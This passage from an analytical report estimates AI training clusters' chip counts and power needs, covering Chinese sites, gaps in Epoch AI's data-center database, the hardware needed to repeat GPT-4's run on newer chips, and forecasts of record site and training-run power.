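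At the time of the November publication, Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much computing capacity as Horinger. Epoch AI's later estimate for Colossus 2 raises the ratio to 18. The gap in power is smaller because Horinger needs about 2.1 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.85 kW for Colossus 2. A site with Huawei's chips therefore needs more cooling equipment for the same computing capacity, which makes it easier to notice.

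### What other Chinese developers disclose

Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no information about the hardware used for at least 40 percent of top models. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer whose training documents mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Journalists have widely reported that DeepSeek also trains on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek has not confirmed this in its technical reports. Some disclosures appear only in Chinese-language announcements, so researchers who search only in English will miss them.

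Some chip counts reported since DeepSeek-V3 are much larger. Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is technically plausible. If each chip needs about 1.5 kW including its share of the other computing equipment, as at Horinger, the cluster needs about 75 MW of IT power. That is 25 times as much as DeepSeek-V3's cluster, and too much for a conventional data center.

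Gerke reports in *Huawei Ascend 950DT* that DeepSeek is also planning a gigawatt-scale cluster with a newer Huawei chip, so the 2,048 H800s are a poor guide to what the company's next models will need.

Outsiders can tie little of China's estimated computing capacity to specific sites. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total in two ways. Adding up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Estimating how much computing China's AI companies need gives 2.8 million, but this method relies more on guesswork. Horinger, one of the largest known sites, would account for about 3 percent of either total.

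### Clusters missing from the lists

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The sites it doesn't list therefore hold about 21 to 70 percent of the total. The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate based on chip sales.

The database's coverage depends heavily on how thoroughly Epoch AI searches. In July 2026, it listed just over 60 sites, which made up about 27 percent of the world total (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). By mid-September it listed 86 sites and covered 44 percent. Companies are unlikely to have built that much in two months, so most of the newly listed capacity probably existed already, unless Epoch AI also changed its estimate of the world total.

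Liang gives the July capacity as about 12 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world total of about 44 million. Even if that total hadn't grown since, the 54 percent now missing from the database would be about 24 million, or 300 times the 80,000 GPUs that Grok 3 probably used. Much of this capacity presumably serves users or sits in many separate clusters, but chip sales can't show how it is divided.

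Epoch AI's list usually leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, which excludes most buildings of the GPT-4 era. Epoch finds many sites through news and company announcements, which are less common for smaller sites, and it considers sites below 100 MW a significant gap. When a company converts existing buildings, as Meta did for its 129,000-GPU cluster, analysts have no construction to notice. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans for them to count.

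If the world had 20 large clusters and 80 small ones, and searchers found 90 percent of the large ones but only 10 percent of the small ones, their list would contain 18 large clusters and 8 small ones. About 70 percent of the listed clusters would be large, compared with 20 percent of all clusters. Anyone relying on the list would greatly overestimate how often AI companies need large facilities.

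Correcting for missed small sites requires knowing how often searchers miss them, and there is little evidence on that. Clymer's image classifier missed all four facilities below 10 MW in its sample. A method that finds half of such sites would still miss all four one time in 16, so the sample is too small to establish how often satellite searches find them.

Lists of clusters are much better evidence about the largest sites than about small ones. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading systems double every year. That finding depends only on identifying the record holders, so hundreds of missing small clusters wouldn't change it. A secret record holder would, but a gigawatt site in the United States would be hard to hide because it needs years of construction, a huge power supply and many permits. The largest site on a list is also a lower limit on the largest that exists,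 if the estimate of its size is right.

Comparisons between countries are less reliable. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites outside the United States to balance its coverage, so average site sizes can't be compared directly. Only three of the 60 or so sites listed in July were in China. That number depends on where Epoch AI had searched and how much local governments publish, as well as on how many large sites China has.

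The public record also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Musk announced Colossus's chip counts, Microsoft's president revealed where OpenAI trained GPT-4, and Meta's engineers described their clusters in papers and talks. A developer with a mid-sized cluster has less reason to publicize it, because its chip count is neither a record nor surprisingly small, as DeepSeek's was. According to Hugging Face, Epoch AI's database of notable models gives the training hardware for only 38 percent of closed models.

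A site missing from public lists may still be known to companies or governments. The Federation of American Scientists notes that SemiAnalysis sells satellite-based data to companies and doesn't publish it. Governments can also use nonpublic records and images. Absence from every list would be good reason to doubt a company's claim to run a gigawatt site in the United States, but almost no evidence against the existence of a 4 MW cluster like DeepSeek's.

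## What the same training run needs on newer chips

Training DeepSeek-V3 took far less computation than training GPT-4, but newer chips do so much more work per watt that a developer could now repeat even GPT-4's run in a small facility. In 2022, GPT-4's run used about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 to 100 days, at roughly 20 MW of IT power.

### Repeating GPT-4's run

The formula for checking GPT-4's chip count can be turned around to give the number of chips that a run needs:

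number of chips = training computation / (peak speed per chip × utilization × running time)

The table applies it to H100s, for a run of 90 days at 35 percent of the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed needed | 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP / 7.78 million seconds | 2.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Peak speed needed | 2.77 × 10¹⁸ / 0.35 | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
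| Number of H100s | 7.9 × 10¹⁸ / 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | 4,000 |
| Server power | 4,000 × 1,275 W | 5.1 MW |
| IT power | 5.1 MW × 1.14 | 5.8 MW |

Meta's planning figure of 1.39 kW per H100 gives 5.6 MW.

The next generation needs even less. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200* lists a peak of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per GPU. The run would therefore need about 1,600 GPUs in 22 racks. At 1.84 kW of server power each, they need 3.3 MW of IT power, or 4 to 5 MW with cooling and losses. Another server of the same generation uses similar power per GPU. NVIDIA's *DGX B200* gives a maximum of about 14.3 kW for eight GPUs, or 1.79 kW each.

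### What the comparison assumes

Part of the saving comes from using lower-precision numbers. OpenAI's A100s probably worked mostly with 16-bit numbers, while the calculation above assumes 8-bit ones. An operation counts as one FLOP in either format, but a chip can do about twice as many per second in 8-bit. NVIDIA's *GB200 NVL72* lists the 16-bit speed as exactly half the 8-bit speed. The next table separates this saving from the rest, again for 90 days at 35 percent of peak.

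| Chip and number format | Chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 25,300 | 23 MW |
| H100, 16-bit | 8,000 | 11.6 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 4,000 | 5.8 MW |
| GB200 GPU, 16-bit | 3,200 | 6.6 MW |
| GB200 GPU, 8-bit | 1,600 | 3.3 MW |

Better chips alone reduce the power by a factor of 3.5, and the change of format halves it again.

Developers may not get that second saving in full. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the electricity research institute EPRI, calls the doubling theoretical because shorter numbers could make training less effective or leave the chips less busy. DeepSeek trained partly in 8-bit arithmetic, and its H800s averaged about 340 trillion FLOP per second, or 17 percent of their 8-bit peak. Meta's H100s averaged about 400 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic, or 20 percent of the 8-bit peak. The H800's slower connections may explain some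 of DeepSeek's result, but reaching 35 percent of the 8-bit peak would still take 1.7 times Meta's speed. At Meta's speed, repeating GPT-4's run in 90 days would take about 7,000 H100s and 10 MW of IT power.

An actual training run of similar size supports the more cautious figure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B, released in June 2024, took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 15 percent less than GPT-4, and drew 8.2 MW, which corresponds to about 6,000 H100s. Using the same formula, Epoch AI estimates 19 MW for GPT-4.

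The comparison also holds the computation fixed, although training a model as good as GPT-4 no longer takes as much. EPRI cites an estimate that better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given result to about a third of the previous year's amount, which would bring it to about a ninth after two years.

### Longer and shorter runs

A developer can also use a smaller cluster by training for longer. The table repeats the calculation for three run lengths and three levels of utilization, measured as a share of the 8-bit peak. The 20 percent rows are close to the utilization Meta achieved.

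| Chip and utilization | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 20% | 21,000 GPUs, 30 MW | 7,000 GPUs, 10 MW | 3,500 GPUs, 5.1 MW |
| H100, 35% | 12,000 GPUs, 17 MW | 4,000 GPUs, 5.8 MW | 2,000 GPUs, 2.9 MW |
| H100, 50% | 8,400 GPUs, 12 MW | 2,800 GPUs, 4.1 MW | 1,400 GPUs, 2.0 MW |
| GB200 GPU, 20% | 8,300 GPUs, 17 MW | 2,800 GPUs, 5.8 MW | 1,400 GPUs, 2.9 MW |
| GB200 GPU, 35% | 4,700 GPUs, 9.9 MW | 1,600 GPUs, 3.3 MW | 790 GPUs, 1.7 MW |
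| GB200 GPU, 50% | 3,300 GPUs, 6.9 MW | 1,100 GPUs, 2.3 MW | 550 GPUs, 1.2 MW |

The same 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP can need anywhere from 1.2 to 30 MW of IT power, so the FLOP count alone isn't enough to work out how big the building was.

Very long runs are unattractive, though. The longest EPRI found among recent large models was Falcon-180B's, at 180 days. EPRI also cites a calculation that no run should last more than 14 to 15 months, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. At the speed they reached, DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs would need almost a year to do GPT-4's training computation, which is within that limit but slow for a company with competitors.

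### Sites have grown faster than chips have improved

Companies have used better chips to train larger models, so the largest facilities have grown even though each unit of work needs less power. Pilz and colleagues studied 57 systems that were among the ten fastest in the world when they started operating. Between 2019 and 2025, the speed of these systems rose 2.5-fold a year, about equally from more chips and from faster ones, while speed per watt rose only 1.34-fold a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.34 implies that power grew 1.9-fold a year, close to the yearly doubling they found.

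At that rate of improvement, the power needed for a fixed computation falls by a quarter each year, reaching a little under a third of its original level after four years. This is consistent with the 3.5-fold reduction for GPT-4's run when both chip generations use 16-bit arithmetic.

Since mid-2024, growth has been somewhat faster. Epoch AI tracked the record for IT power at a single site.

| Date | Record holder | IT power |
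|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion, Nebraska | 237 MW |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |

A line fitted to these six records gives growth by a factor of 2.3 a year, or a doubling every 10 months. The fit has only six points, and in two of them New Carlisle broke its own record. Epoch AI reran the fit 10,000 times with random errors in the dates and power estimates, and most of the growth rates fell between factors of 1.5 and 2.9 a year.

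The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Capacity per watt therefore rose about 1.4-fold a year, slightly faster than Pilz and colleagues found for earlier systems.

Large sites can therefore hold many training runs that would each once have needed a whole cluster. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta could repeat GPT-4's run 23 times a month, or about 70 times in the 90 to 100 days that the original took. The site then had 321 MW of IT power, or 4.6 MW for each of the 70 runs. Lee assumed 16-bit arithmetic, and the result implies that the chips reach about half their 16-bit peak, compared with Meta's 38 to 43 percent. Lee expected Colossus 2 to manage more than twice as many runs by the end of 2026, and Colossus 2 now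 has about four times the computing capacity that Atlanta had.

### Forecasts for a single run

EPRI estimates that the largest training runs of 2025 needed 100 to 150 MW of facility power. The upper figure is based on the assumption that Grok 3 used all of the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, which is probably more than the run needed.

To forecast later runs, EPRI divides the growth in training computation by the growth in running time and in energy efficiency:

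growth in power = growth in computation / (growth in running time × growth in efficiency)

With rounded historical rates, the power needed grows by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year. EPRI expects computation to keep growing about 4.2-fold a year and efficiency to improve by 33 to 52 percent a year, partly through 8-bit arithmetic. It expects running times to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year, since many runs already last around 100 days. On these assumptions, power has to grow 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold a year, reaching 1 to 2 gigawatts per run by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

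The weak point is the assumption that computation will keep growing at the same pace once training runs stop getting longer. EPRI acknowledges that companies might instead accept slower growth.

The next table compares the forecasts with late-2026 estimates. The second and third rows extend the growth rates from Epoch AI and EPRI to the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Forecast value | Latest estimate |
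|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, leading system in June 2026 | 600 MW of facility power | Colossus 2: about 1,320 MW |
| Epoch AI's trend, largest site in late November 2026 | About 1,400 MW of IT power | Colossus 2: 1,246 MW |
| EPRI, largest run at the end of 2026 | About 450 to 750 MW of facility power | No published figure |

Pilz and colleagues' forecast was too low by more than half, partly because of its starting point. They put Colossus 1 at about 300 MW in March 2025 using a PUE of 1.10, while Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 for such a company gives 389 MW. They also count systems on one continuous campus, while Epoch AI's sites can include separate buildings that may not be networked together. Even so, the largest sites passed a gigawatt of facility power more than a year before June 2027, when their trend would have reached it.

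The forecast for single runs is harder to judge because developers have not disclosed their runs, although the sites are large enough to host runs of the forecast size. Grok 5 had at most 220,000 GPUs available in June 2026, or nearly 700 MW of facility power. That is within EPRI's range for the end of the year, but the run probably used less.

Past training runs have used different shares of the available computing capacity. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed, according to Pilz and colleagues. A tenth of Colossus 2's present facility power would be about 170 MW. However, their ratio uses each system's speed in its fastest number format, and would be closer to five for runs in 16-bit arithmetic on chips that also support 8-bit. Grok 3, by contrast, probably used most of its site.

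The sites now planned fit only the lower end of EPRI's range for 2030. The largest that Epoch AI expects by mid-2028 is Fairwater Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 2.7 gigawatts for the facility. The three record sites Epoch AI projected for 2028 have only about half the power that its trend predicts. A line fitted to the planned sites has power doubling every 20 months, which would bring the record to about 5.4 gigawatts in early 2030. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence of a slowdown, because there are few points and construction dates can move. Its expected date for Hyperion, one of the three sites, has slipped since it made the projection in September.

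### One run at several sites

A developer can split a training run across several sites if it is too large for any one of them. Google did this with Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5. According to EPRI, Google's technical report says that Gemini 1.5 trained on several pods of 4,096 TPU v4 chips in multiple data centers. Jeff Dean, one of the project's leaders, later said in a podcast that the data centers were in more than one metropolitan area. Google has not published the distance between them.

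EPRI judges that sites thousands of miles apart could in principle train a model together despite network delays, though the delays make training less efficient. It suggests that companies keep building giant campuses because they can still find places with enough power.

A very large run can still need large sites when it is divided. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarizes a 2025 study by Sevilla and Troynikov of a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Each site would need about 830 MW, more than Fairwater Atlanta. Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they divide runs this way. A 150 MW run could be shared by eight sites of about 20 MW, each the size of an ordinary data center.
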